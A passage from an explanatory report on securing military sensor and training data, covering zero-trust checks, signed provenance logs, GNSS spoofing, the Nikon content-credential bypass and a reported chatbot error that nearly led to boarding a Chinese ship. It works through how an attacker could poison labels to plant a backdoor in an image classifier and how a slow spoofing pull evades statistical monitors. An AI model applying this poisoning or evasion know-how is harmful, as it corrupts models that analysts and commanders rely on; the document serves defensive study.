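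A gateway typically accepts only a few file formats and checks every field against a written specification. For example, latitude must be between −90 and 90 degrees, and the time can't be in the future. The specification for a small drone might reject any altitude above 6,000 metres. The gateway also checks that the frame's tags permit the transfer. Some gateways use a one-way link, such as an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so that no data can travel back.

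These checks mainly stop incoming malformed files that could exploit a flaw in the receiving software, and outgoing leaks of secrets. They also catch impossible values, but they would miss a position reported 12 km from the true one, because it is still a valid latitude and longitude.

Some gateways also invalidate the camera's signature, because they rebuild every file to remove hidden code and this changes the file's bytes. Such a gateway has to check the camera's signature before rebuilding the file, then sign the rebuilt file itself. Analysts on the top-secret side then have to trust the gateway as well as the camera.

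### Three attacks on the same design

Suppose an outsider gets into the labelling contractor's network and wants to change "launcher" to "lorry" on certain pictures. His own computer has no certificate, so the policy engine refuses it even if he has a labeller's password. If he finds a flaw that lets him edit the stored labels directly, their signatures no longer match and the training store rejects the altered labels. His best chance is to take over a labeller's computer while she is logged in. Even then, he can relabel only the pictures on her list, and the second labeller will usually choose a different label from his.

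With two labellers' computers he could do more. If 100 labellers share a million pictures, and software assigns each picture to two of them at random, there are 4,950 possible pairs. Any one pair shares about

1,000,000 / 4,950 ≈ 200 pictures

The outsider could put matching false labels only on these 200 pictures, rather than on any of the million, and many of the 200 wouldn't show a launcher. They could still be enough for a backdoor, because the invented classifier in the previous section needed only 50 poisoned pictures, though it learned from a much smaller set. The design makes this attack much harder but doesn't rule it out. An attacker who took over the policy engine could also approve his own requests. Rose and colleagues list subversion of the decision process among the threats to such an architecture.

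A compromised camera is harder to stop because it has a genuine key. If the attacker replaced the camera's stored software, the hashes no longer match the approved list and the policy engine rejects its frames. But attestation often measures a program only when it loads, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in the running program leaves the hashes unchanged. If an attacker gets malicious code into the manufacturer's official update, the hashes of the malicious version are added to the approved list. Either attacker can erase the launcher from the frame before the chip signs it.

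The architecture still limits the damage. The compromised camera can't alter other cameras' frames or add labels, and the log lists every frame it supplied, so engineers can remove all its frames and retrain the model. But someone has to discover the compromise first, perhaps because another sensor detected the launcher.

An adversary may also get hold of the sensor itself. DoW CIO's *Zero Trust for Operational Technology*, which covers equipment that monitors or controls physical processes, warns that its security controls may not prevent a compromise by an adversary with physical access. A sensor on a remote hillside or in a crashed drone is much easier to reach than a server in a locked room.

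The design does not stop a spoofed navigation signal. Suppose the drone's receiver accepts a false signal and computes a position 12 km too far east. The camera is genuine, its software is approved and it has the right to add frames. Its signature covers the false position, and both labellers correctly mark the launcher. In live use, the frame places the launcher at the wrong crossroads, and analysts may trust that location more because the frame passed every check.

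A spoofer might also be able to use the access rules to block genuine pictures. The policy engine can use a device's location as a signal, and a rule might accept frames only from the drone's assigned area. If the spoofer shifted the drone's reported position outside that area, the system could reject its frames. The same rule would block some frames whose reported positions are far off, but it would accept frames with a smaller shift that stayed within the area.

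| Check | Outsider changes labels | Camera's software is compromised | Camera's receiver gets a spoofed signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device identity | Refuses his own computer | Passes | Passes |
| Software attestation | Refuses unapproved software | Detects replaced software, may miss an attack on a running program | Passes |
| Separate rights | Limit a hijacked account to its own list | Limit the camera to adding frames | No effect |
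| Signature | Exposes direct edits | Valid | Valid |
| Format and range | Passes | Passes if the values are plausible | Passes if the values are plausible |
| Log | Shows which account made the change | Lists every frame to remove | Lists the flight's frames, if anyone suspects them |

### Official definitions and wider claims

The official definitions of zero trust are limited to access control. NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Discovery Phase* (2026) emphasises continuous authentication and authorisation of every user, device and application. DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD's Compliance with the FY 2022 National Defense Authorization* (2025) uses a similar definition. Under these definitions, a properly authorised user can still submit a false report.

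In its 2024 guidance, NSA seems to use "continuous verification of the operational picture" to mean verifying the state of the network, because it says in the same sentence that the information determines access. A military officer could read the phrase more broadly, because in military use the operational picture is a map of where the forces are.

Some security vendors make the broader claim that zero trust validates content. One type of product takes every incoming file apart and rebuilds it without anything that could contain hidden code. This does check content, but only narrowly. It can make a photograph safe to open, but it doesn't check whether a launcher in the photograph is real or a plywood decoy.

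There is a reasonable case for the wider use, since "never trust, always verify" is good advice for sensor readings too, and a zero-trust architecture can act on the results of a content test. If a separate program finds that a frame's position conflicts with a radar track, it can tag the frame as suspect, and the training store will then reject it. But someone has to build that test, and a buyer who acquires only an access-control system won't get it.

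### How far the Pentagon has got

The Pentagon divides its zero-trust requirements into a target level, the minimum needed against known threats, and an advanced level. All its components and supporting contractors must reach the target level by 30 September 2027, the end of fiscal year 2027, and the advanced level by fiscal year 2032, according to MeriTalk's *DISA Prepares New ICAM, Thunderdome Procurement Opportunities*. DISA, the agency that runs the Pentagon's shared networks, has installed its own zero-trust system, Thunderdome, at more than 500 sites.

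The Navy's Flank Speed, a large cloud service for office work, has completed all 91 target-level zero-trust activities and 60 of the 61 advanced ones, according to DoW CIO's *In the News*. This is good evidence that modern office software can meet the standard, but weaker evidence that an archive taking data from old sensors can.

Progress elsewhere is harder to judge. In November 2026 Greg Bird, of the US civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, said that 20 of 24 major defence IT programmes had begun adopting zero trust as of 2025, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026). Some of those programmes could have done very little so far. Bird argued that agencies should now measure whether their tools detect threats and limit attackers' movements, instead of just counting installations.

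The inspector general's April 2025 audit found that the Pentagon had produced its strategy but had not finished its policies for operational technology, critical data, infrastructure and weapon systems. The auditors examined 11 of 45 component plans, and 7 contained everything the law required. One reason officials gave for the gaps was that they first had to identify all their IT equipment. *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance as They Refine Zero Trust* (2026), from Congress's audit office, GAO, found that 17 of 22 civilian agencies had not fully followed planning guidance. GAO did not examine the Pentagon, but some of those agencies also had incomplete lists of their equipment and users, and an agency can't write access rules for a database it doesn't know it has.

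Identity is another weak point. Ryan McArthur, a senior Pentagon technology official, acknowledged in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Seeks to Modernize IT Beyond Network Consolidation* that the Pentagon and the armed services run several separate systems for managing identities and access. A labeller who changes jobs could lose her account in one system but keep it in another.

In December 2026, after a reported data breach of Cloud One, the Air Force's cloud platform, experts described zero trust as a moving target rather than an end state (Bernstein, 2026, *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust*).

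The Pentagon's deadlines may also reveal little about the most sensitive intelligence. DoD OIG notes that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, not the Pentagon, is responsible for zero trust on the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, the main top-secret network.

Zero-trust work on sensors and weapons has barely started. The Pentagon issued guidance for operational technology in November 2025, with 84 target activities and 21 advanced ones but no deadline (Perez, *DOD Issues Zero Trust OT Guidance*). A month later, DoW CIO's *Zero Trust Sprint Update* (2025) gave fiscal year 2030 as a notional date for reaching the target level. But UA.News' *Pentagon names 2030 as target for cyber protection of weapons*, which relays a December 2026 Defense News report, says the rollout to operational technology and weapon systems will begin in 2030. Either the schedule has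 slipped or the two dates refer to different milestones.

It isn't always clear which rules apply to a sensor. Defense Daily's *DoD Zeroes In on Boosting Cybersecurity for Systems That Sustain the Military* counts sensors and radars as operational technology, but the 2025 guidance doesn't cover the inside of a weapon system, including its targeting and firing systems. The guidance would probably cover a weather sensor at an air base but not the targeting camera on an armed drone. In December 2025 the Pentagon expected to publish a new strategy for systems beyond ordinary IT around March 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon plans to publish zero trust strategy 2.0 in early 2026* (2025). A year later, UA.News still described the protection of weapon systems as at an early stage.

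Old equipment will slow this down. The DoW CIO acknowledges that operators of physical systems often put availability and safety ahead of data integrity. They may therefore prefer to keep a sensor running even when they can't verify what software it has. New hardware can take a long time to approve and install. A US Coast Guard representative said that certifying a gun system takes 15 years, and that some hardware changes require cutting open a ship's hull.

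## Recording and verifying where data came from

Provenance is the verifiable record of where data came from and every step that changed it. Access rules control who can change data, but an engineer who later opens a training set also needs to know what people and programs did to the data before it reached her. Many archives keep some history in file names, spreadsheets and comment fields, but anyone who can edit the data can usually edit those too, so this history proves little.

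### One picture and five entries

A verifiable history needs hashes, digital signatures and a log that people can add to but not quietly rewrite.

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing one pixel in an image changes about half of the hash's bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. Trying files at random would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. A log can therefore store the short hash instead of the image.

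An attacker who can replace both the picture and the stored hash can defeat a check that relies on the hash alone, but can't forge a signature without the signer's private key. The signer's software computes the signature from the hash and that key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which can't be used to produce new signatures.

The log links its entries by giving each one a hash that also depends on the entry before it:

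hₙ = hash(entryₙ + hₙ₋₁)

The plus sign again means joining the items end to end. The latest hash therefore depends on every entry in the log.

Suppose a drone's camera photographs a missile launcher at a crossroads, and the picture ends up in a training set. The log might look like this, with invented four-character codes in place of real hashes, which are usually 64 characters long.

| Entry | What happened | Input | Result | Signer |
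|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Camera C17 took a frame | None | Frame 8f2a | Camera |
| 2 | A program cropped the frame | 8f2a | Crop 31c9 | Cropping program |
| 3 | A labeller marked "launcher" | 31c9 | Label 77d0 | Labeller |
| 4 | The archive manager added both to dataset version 12 | 31c9, 77d0 | Dataset e5b4 | Archive manager |
| 5 | The training program built detector M3 | e5b4 | Model 0a6e | Training program |

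The camera's signature doesn't match the crop, because the camera signed the whole frame. Entry 2 links the crop to that frame. An auditor can take the original frame, repeat the crop and check that the result is 31c9, if the archive has kept the original and recorded exactly where the program cut it.

### One label changed a month later

Suppose that someone later changes "launcher" to "lorry" in entry 3. What an auditor finds depends on which keys he had.

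Without the labeller's key, he can't produce a valid signature for the new label, so the check on entry 3 fails. If he has the key, or is the labeller, he can sign "lorry" correctly. But the new label has a different hash, say b812, and entry 4 still lists 77d0. The hash of entry 3 has also changed, which breaks the link to everything after it. To hide the change, he would have to rewrite entries 4 and 5 and get the archive manager and the training program to sign them again.

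An attacker who controls the log and all the keys can rewrite the log so that it is consistent throughout. The defence is to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere the attacker can't reach. If a partner agency records hₙ every evening, the rewritten log won't produce the same value.

These checks don't catch a labeller who marked the launcher as a lorry in the first place. Her signature is valid, the hashes match, and the log shows only that she was responsible for the label. An honest correction doesn't set off an alarm either, because she makes it by adding a sixth entry that replaces the third.

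Checking a million labels one by one is slow, so engineers often arrange the hashes in a tree. They hash each label, hash the results in pairs, and repeat until a single hash is left for the whole dataset. If that hash is wrong, a program can compare the tree with a trusted copy and follow the mismatch down to the altered label. With 2²⁰ labels, or about a million, this takes 20 steps. Proving that one label belongs to the dataset also takes only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

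### From one camera to every model

The same log lets engineers search forwards. Suppose they discover that someone tampered with camera C17 between 3 and 19 May. A program can take every frame the camera supplied in that period, find each log entry that lists one of them as an input, and repeat the search with the results. In this invented case it finds 400 frames, 1,100 crops, versions 12 and 13 of the dataset, and detectors M3 and M4. It also finds M7, which was not trained directly on C17 frames but inherited M3's parameters when engineers adapted M3 to build it.

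The search stops wherever somebody failed to record a link. If engineers used M3 to label pictures from other cameras, each of those labels needs an entry that names M3. Otherwise M3's errors can pass into the next detector through pictures that seem unrelated to C17. The search also misses copies sent to a partner, unless the partner keeps a compatible log.

The result is a list of models that may have been affected. A few hundred altered frames in a large dataset may have done nothing to M4, but engineers would still have to retrain it without them to find out. The dates of the tampering are also uncertain in practice. If investigators have to guess when it began, choosing an earlier date means discarding more good pictures.

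### What the agencies recommended in May 2025

The NSA, the FBI, CISA and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain recommended records of this kind in May 2025. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends that organisations sign the original version of their data, that whoever changes it sign the revision, and that organisations keep a signed, append-only ledger of changes. A picture that someone permanently crops, resizes or flips becomes a new entry. The guidance also recommends that software check the database's certificate before each training run, and that engineers abort the run and audit the whole database if the check fails.

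The agencies ask for signatures that can resist quantum computers. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out many current systems' private keys from their public keys, and then nobody could trust old signatures made with those private keys. This matters for an archive that will still be supplying training data in twenty years.

Append-only storage conflicts with the need to delete data. The agencies accept that old material may need to be deleted. An archive can delete a picture but keep its hash in the log, so that auditors can still see that the picture existed and which models used it.

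Data from outside an organisation is harder to verify. The agencies want the buyer to sign a dataset on arrival, but the signature can only show that nobody has changed the data since then. For earlier changes they rely on suppliers, who should certify that their data and models contain no known compromised data, though a supplier could honestly certify a dataset with a backdoor that nobody has found.

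Material collected by web crawlers has no original to compare with, so NSA and its partners suggest checking for agreement across websites. A developer might accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites. This makes poisoning harder for an attacker with a single site, but it does much less against the Pravda network, which can put the same story on dozens of sites by itself.

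Some of the agencies' advice on poisoning is outdated. They suggest adding clean examples to outnumber the poisoned ones when the poisoned ones are few, but the 250-document experiment, published later that year, showed that this can fail. The agencies also suggest using the speed of a change to distinguish drift from an attack, because drift is usually gradual and attacks are usually abrupt. That may catch a crude attack, but it would miss most backdoors, and a patient adversary can evade it by adding bad data slowly.

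The agencies also recommend content credentials, which are signed records that can cover a picture's origin and later edits. NSA and its partners caution that such a record offers useful context but can't by itself show that the picture is "true". Examples from satellite navigation and a consumer camera show that a false record can carry a valid signature.

### Genuine navigation messages that arrive late

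Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, authenticates its civilian messages through Open Service Navigation Message Authentication. Its designers couldn't give every receiver the same secret key, because anyone could buy a receiver and try to extract it. A full signature on every message would also take up too much of a very slow broadcast.

The satellites instead send each message with a short code computed from a key that nobody outside the system has yet. About half a minute later they broadcast the key, and the receiver uses it to check the stored message against its code. An attacker can't use the released key to forge a message, because the receiver accepts only codes that arrived before the key's release. The receiver also checks that each new key hashes to the previous one, so an attacker can't make up a key.

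A successful check proves that Galileo wrote the message. The message contains the satellite's orbit and the time of transmission, but the receiver works out its position from the moment of arrival, and no key protects that. An attacker can pick up the genuine signals with his own antenna and immediately rebroadcast them at higher power. The victim's receiver then measures, for each satellite *i*,

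ρᵢ = |a − sᵢ| + c·(b + d)

where a is the position of the attacker's antenna, sᵢ the satellite's position, c the speed of light, b the receiver's clock error and d the extra delay. This is the ordinary equation for measuring a position, with the attacker's antenna in place of the receiver. The receiver therefore computes the position of the attacker's antenna and treats the extra delay as an error in its own clock. If the antenna stands 12 km east of the drone, the drone's frames will carry a position 12 km too far east, and every navigation message behind that position will have passed its check.

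The radio signal takes at least 40 microseconds to cross those 12 km, a delay far too short for the half-minute rule to detect. A receiver with a very stable clock might detect the sudden jump. An attacker can also produce a position of his choice by delaying each satellite's signal by a different amount, but he needs more equipment to separate the signals first.

Authentication still makes ordinary spoofing harder, since the attacker can't invent or edit messages. A useful log entry would record whether the receiver had authenticated the messages and how much it had corrected its clock. If someone later suspects a replay, engineers can search the archive for other flights with a similar clock jump.

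### A Nikon camera that signed other cameras' pictures

In August 2025, Nikon launched an authenticity service for its Z6III camera, mainly for news organisations and others who need trustworthy pictures. The camera attached content credentials that followed a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Within about a week, a photographer, Adam Horshack, got the camera to sign a picture it hadn't taken.

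Horshack owned two Z6IIIs, only one of which had the service. According to Videomaker's *Nikon announces temporary suspension of its Authenticity Service*, he used the camera without it to photograph a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!" and moved the memory card to the other. He then used the multiple-exposure feature, which combines several pictures into one, to overlay this photograph with a blank frame taken with the lens cap on. The result looked just like the original photograph but had valid credentials, and a public verification website accepted it.

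That experiment used a real photograph, though only of a screenshot. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* reports that Horshack then wrote software that could convert any digital picture into Nikon's raw file format. He generated a picture of a pug flying an airliner, inserted it into a file from his ordinary camera and repeated the overlay, and the other camera signed the resulting image.

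As heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* points out, he bypassed the cryptography without breaking it. The camera correctly signed the file that its software produced. But people who saw the credentials assumed that the camera's own lens and sensor had captured the whole scene, which the software never checked. A safer camera would sign a combined picture only if each part already had a valid signature, or would list the unsigned part in the credentials.

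Horshack could also alter some of the camera data stored with a picture without invalidating its credentials, according to Canon Rumors' *Nikon Temporarily Suspends Z6III Content Credential Program*. It is unclear which fields he could alter. If they included the time or place, an analyst would have more reason to worry about those fields than about the picture.

### What revocation did

Nikon suspended the service in early September and later told users it would invalidate every certificate it had issued for the cameras. The suspension stopped new cameras from getting certificates, but PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that cameras with existing certificates could keep signing until their owners connected them to Nikon's cloud service.

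Revocation also works only if somebody checks for it. The available verification tools could check whether a certificate was still valid, but didn't by default, so Horshack's false pictures continued to pass until he switched the check on. Nikon couldn't change the default because other people maintain the tools. Horshack therefore asked the developers of one tool to change it. He thought Nikon had done everything it could.

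Honest photographers were also affected, as Nikon told them that the credentials on their existing pictures no longer counted as proof of origin. A company can sometimes keep older credentials valid by revoking only those signed after a certain date, but the flaw had probably been in the firmware since its release, so Nikon had no safe date to choose.

A military archive could avoid part of this problem by making its intake store check every certificate for revocation. It would have more trouble keeping its revocation list current on a secret network with no outside connection, or on a drone that has been out of contact for days.

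### Photographs of screens, and stolen keys

Someone can display a false picture on a good screen and photograph it, and no firmware update can prevent this. The signature will be correct because the camera did take the photograph. A camera that also measures distance could record that everything in the scene was equally far away, which would not be true of a real street. This trick is a greater danger with photographs from people on the ground than with drone video, because few adversaries could hold a screen in front of a drone.

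A thief who has a camera's private key can sign any picture on his own computer, and no mathematical test can distinguish his signatures from the camera's. Giving each camera its own key limits the damage from a stolen key to one camera's pictures, and keeping the key in a protected chip makes it harder to steal. Sensors that are too old or small to sign their own readings need a nearby gateway to sign for them, so a thief would target the gateway's key, which would let him forge readings from all of them.

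The log can help to expose the theft of a key. If each camera numbers its frames, the thief and the real camera will eventually use the same number, and the archive will receive two different frames with that number. The order of entries also limits what the thief can do. If he steals the key on 3 May, he can date a forged frame 1 April, but he can't insert it among April's entries without changing every later hash. Engineers can therefore keep the frames that reached the log before 3 May and treat later ones as suspect. This works less well for a camera that stores its pictures for weeks before uploading them, because its genuine frames will look backdated.

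### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

The mistake began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence from government databases and misidentified the cargo. The analyst missed the error, used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

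Commanders treated the report as accurate, and one of CNN's sources said it "almost started a war". According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, boarding teams were preparing and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely, realised that a chatbot had produced its contents, and stopped the operation.

CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo* notes that it was also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. The distinction may not matter much, since a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. A defence official told The Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and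 is committed to verifying its intelligence rigorously (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*).

Many outlets carried the story, but they all relied on CNN, which relied on four anonymous sources, so the reports amount to one account. It is detailed and plausible, and the Pentagon did not deny it, but some details could still be wrong.

There is no attacker in this account, but an adversary could use the same route by publishing a false page about a ship where a chatbot is likely to find it.

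### Lineage fields that could have exposed the error

A report's lineage, or provenance, is the sources, models and people behind each of its claims. A report could carry this information in separate fields, as the training log does for pictures. Some of these fields would have given commanders a better chance of catching the error before the aircraft took off.

| Field | Would it have helped in time? |
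|---|---|
| Exact passage behind each claim | Probably. A reader could have looked for the nuclear components in the intelligence on the manifest |
| Whether a person or a model reached each conclusion | Probably. Officials learned this only shortly before the boarding |
| What the analyst checked, and against which source | Possibly, if a reviewer had noticed that nobody had checked the cargo |
| The question and documents given to the model | Possibly, but mainly useful to investigators |
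| The analyst's signature | No. The analyst really did write and send the report |
| Hashes of the source documents | No. Nobody is known to have altered them |
| Standard format and markings | No. They made the report look reliable |

A link to the exact passage looks the most useful, because a reader can check it without knowing anything about AI. It might still have failed if the manifest listed something ambiguous, such as a metal with both civilian and nuclear uses, because the passage could then have seemed to support the chatbot. A language model can also cite a passage that doesn't support its claim. Software that only checks for a link would let that claim through, so somebody has to read the passage.

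In ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle*, Daniel Suitor, a former targeting analyst, proposes a similar record that would follow a report from one office to the next and include what the AI proposed and what the analyst accepted or rejected. He points out that when an analyst pastes only part of a report into an AI system, a later reviewer can't see what is missing. Suitor now works for a company that sells such systems to intelligence agencies, so he has a commercial interest, but the ship case supports his point.

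Lineage would also help with cleaning up afterwards. Stopping the boarding did not remove the false claim from any document that had already repeated it. The forward search that finds every model trained on a bad camera's frames can also find every report that cited the false one. CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before.

Accurate provenance data doesn't help if people ignore it. *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), an article by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, cites a CNN report that US commanders ignored a warning that their intelligence was badly out of date before the strike on the school in Minab. If so, a date beside the building on the map would only have repeated the warning.

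### Rules for marking AI-assisted reports

No public US rule from 2026 appears to require analysts to mark which parts of an intelligence report came from AI, although individual agencies may have unpublished rules. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that, according to experts who spoke to CNN, different parts of the government use different tools and safety standards, and there is no single standard for verifying what the tools produce. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, has said that analysts are experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite AI-enabled findings. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* treats the right way to do this as an open question.

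Older rules address part of this problem. Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets nine standards for analysis, which The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage* traces to the failures before the September 2001 attacks and over Iraq's weapons. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources and distinguish evidence from their own judgements. A chatbot's inference about a ship's cargo is neither evidence nor an analyst's judgement, but readers can easily mistake it for evidence in a normally formatted report. It is unclear whether the directive applied to the report about the ship.

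Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, called for inspectors general to investigate both the ship case and the Minab strike. They blamed the administration for putting AI adoption ahead of AI governance, and criticised its decision to revoke an earlier national security memorandum on the subject. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released did not independently establish the failures. The senators also wrote that strong standards should keep AI-generated errors out of every report that agencies distribute. Marking can't keep all such errors out, but it can help reviewers see where to look for them.

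A single "AI-assisted" mark on the front page would probably do little good. If analysts use AI to translate, summarise and lay out most of their reports, most reports will have the mark and readers will stop noticing it. Marking individual claims would be more useful. In the ship case, a front-page mark would have covered both the chatbot's conclusion about the cargo and the later layout work, and a commander could not have told which the AI had done.

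## Testing live readings as they arrive

A drone's reported position can have a valid signature, be stored in a tamper-proof log and still be wrong by 12 km. A service therefore also needs continuous validation, which means testing every reading on arrival against information the system already has. The system tests a position mainly against a prediction of where the drone should be.

### Predict, compare, score, decide

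Suppose a drone's satellite receiver reports a position every second. Software predicts each new position by adding the movement that the drone's inertial sensors measured to its last estimate. The difference between the reported and predicted positions is called the residual. It is never zero, because sensors and predictions are always slightly wrong, so the software has to judge whether it is unusually large.

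The standard test scales the squared residual by its expected variance:

score = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r

Here r is the residual and Σ describes how widely the residuals of genuine readings normally spread. If the errors to the east and north are independent and both have a standard deviation of σ, this becomes

score = (r_east² + r_north²) / σ²

For normally distributed errors, the score follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, one for each direction. The chance that a genuine reading scores above t is then e^(−t/2). Setting this to 1 percent gives a threshold of −2 ln 0.01, or 9.21.

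If σ is 10 metres, a reading 12 metres too far east and 5 metres too far south scores 1.69 and passes. A reading 30 metres too far east and 20 metres too far north scores 13 and fails. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) gives the false-alarm rate as one divided by the average number of readings between false alarms, so this drone would produce a false alarm about every 100 seconds.

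If the software accepts the reading, it moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading. If the score is between 9.21 and 13.82, the software might give the reading less weight, so that the estimate moves less. If the score is above 13.82, which happens with only 0.1 percent of genuine readings, it might quarantine the reading, continue from the prediction alone and tag the frame "suspect". Quarantine is better than deletion because a surprising reading can be true. When the software uses the same test to track an enemy ship, a sudden turn by the ship also produces a large residual, and that reading may be especially important.

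Down-weighting works badly if the software gives more weight to the wrong sensor. *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025) found that Google Play's location service preferred satellite positions to network positions, even when the satellite positions were spoofed, as long as they appeared precise.

This test easily catches crude spoofing. At Jammertest 2024, a large field trial in Norway, one spoofed receiver's reported time jumped by 5 hours and its reported position by more than 250 km, according to *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (2025).

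### How a slow pull gets through

A patient spoofer moves the false position a little at a time. Each false reading that passes the test shifts the estimate, and the next prediction starts from that estimate.

Suppose the software moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards each reading, and the spoofer pulls the reported position east at v metres per second. The estimate lags behind until each correction matches the pull:

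0.2·r = v, which gives r = 5v

If an attacker shifts the reported position by 1 metre per second, the residual settles at 5 metres. This raises the average score from 2 to 2.25, so nearly every reading still passes. After an hour the position is wrong by 3.6 km, but the residual is still about 5 metres.

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small residuals that keep pointing the same way. For a pull to the east, the software might calculate

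S = max(0, previous S + r_east/σ − 0.5)

and raise an alarm when S passes 5. The 0.5 is an allowance that keeps ordinary noise from building up. Another version, in *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020), adds up the squared score instead.

The next table gives approximate calculations for the invented drone, with independent noise and counting from when the residual has settled.

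| Pull to the east | Settled residual | Average readings before a chi-square alarm | Average readings before a CUSUM alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | 100 | 940 |
| 0.1 m/s | 0.5 m | 99 | 620 |
| 0.5 m/s | 2.5 m | 87 | 140 |
| 1 m/s | 5 m | 62 | 38 |
| 2 m/s | 10 m | 25 | 10 |
| 10 m/s | 50 m | 1 | 2 |

If the spoofer shifts the drone's position by 1 metre per second, the chi-square test alarms every 62 readings instead of every 100, a difference an operator could easily attribute to chance. The CUSUM alarms after about 38 readings instead of 940, when the position is only about 40 metres off. At 0.1 metres per second, even the CUSUM's alarms are hard to tell from its usual false ones. But at that rate the spoofer would need two hours to move the position by 720 metres and 33 hours to move it by 12 km. The CUSUM therefore limits how much damage a spoofer can do in one flight.

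A smaller allowance would catch slower pulls, but it would also cause more false alarms unless the operator raised the alarm level and accepted a longer delay. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) notes that no exact formula gives the CUSUM alarm level for a chosen false-alarm rate, although engineers can approximate it as closely as they like.

### A clock that was wrong by a millisecond

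A spoofer can also shift the receiver's clock without changing its reported position. This matters to intelligence services that locate a radio transmitter by comparing when its signal reached different sensors, because a clock error of one microsecond causes a distance error of about 300 metres.

Baweja (2026), in *A Conditional Timing Protection Level*, analysed a recording from Jammertest 2024 in which a slow spoof pulled a receiver's clock off by about 1.01 milliseconds. The receiver continued to report an accuracy of 51 nanoseconds or better, although its actual error was about 20,000 times that.

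Baweja ran a CUSUM test on the recording, with the same allowance of 0.5 and alarm level of 5 as in the drone example. It first raised an alarm about 560 seconds after the attack began. By then the clock was wrong by 993 microseconds, almost the full amount, so the test gave essentially no protection.

A different check, which compared the satellites with one another, did much better. The receiver was stationary at a known position, so Baweja could calculate its clock error from each satellite separately. These values normally agreed to within about 22 nanoseconds, and Baweja set the alarm at 110. The spoofer did not keep the satellites perfectly consistent, so the alarm went off roughly four minutes before the spoofer had full control. The clock was then wrong by between 0.3 and 3.7 microseconds, depending on how Baweja estimated its normal behaviour. In a second recording, someone rebroadcast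 genuine signals, and the disagreement between satellites peaked at 1,114 nanoseconds. The check can therefore catch at least some of the replays that get past Galileo's message authentication.

These results come from one receiver and two attacks, and a better transmitter might keep the satellites consistent. Baweja also calculates that a pull slower than about 11 nanoseconds per second would never trigger the CUSUM, yet could add up to 955 microseconds in a day. The calculation leaves out random noise, which would cause some alarms anyway, but an operator might dismiss them as false.

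The slowest attacks were also hard to detect in other recent tests. *GNSS Spoofing Detection in TDD Networks* (2026) covers mobile networks, whose base stations need a common clock. Its detector caught more than 95 percent of attacks within five minutes if they shifted the clock by at least 0.5 nanoseconds per second, with a false positive rate of 0.8 to 0.9 percent. It missed most attacks at 0.1 nanoseconds per second, which shifted the clock by only 30 nanoseconds in five minutes.

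For road vehicles, *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that a learned detector responded four readings after one attack began and three after another. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2026) compared a learned detector with a conventional one that uses a Kalman filter, the usual software for predicting and correcting a position. Each detector caught both attacks, but the conventional one was faster on average and raised no false alarms. Two attacks are too few to establish a detection rate.

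Ordinary reception problems can look like an attack. In an experiment described in *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026), residuals between satellite and inertial measurements reliably exposed strong spoofing on three phones, but the residuals also rose when signals were weak or had bounced off buildings.

### Pictures and text have no predicted next value

Software can predict a drone's next position but not the next photograph in an archive or the next post on a social network. Monitors for photographs and posts therefore compare a recent batch with a reference batch that people have already checked.

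The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs one number per item, such as a detector's confidence score. It finds the largest gap between the two batches:

D = max |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

where F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. If 20 percent of the reference scores were below 0.5, and 35 percent of this week's are, D is at least 0.15. With 1,000 scores in each batch, chance alone would push D above 0.06 only about 5 percent of the time. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) keeps the reference fixed, so that it can't gradually adapt to the changes it is supposed to reveal.

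A second measure, maximum mean discrepancy or MMD, uses the average similarity between pairs of embeddings, which software can compute for pictures as well as text:

MMD² = similarity within recent + similarity within reference − 2 × similarity between batches

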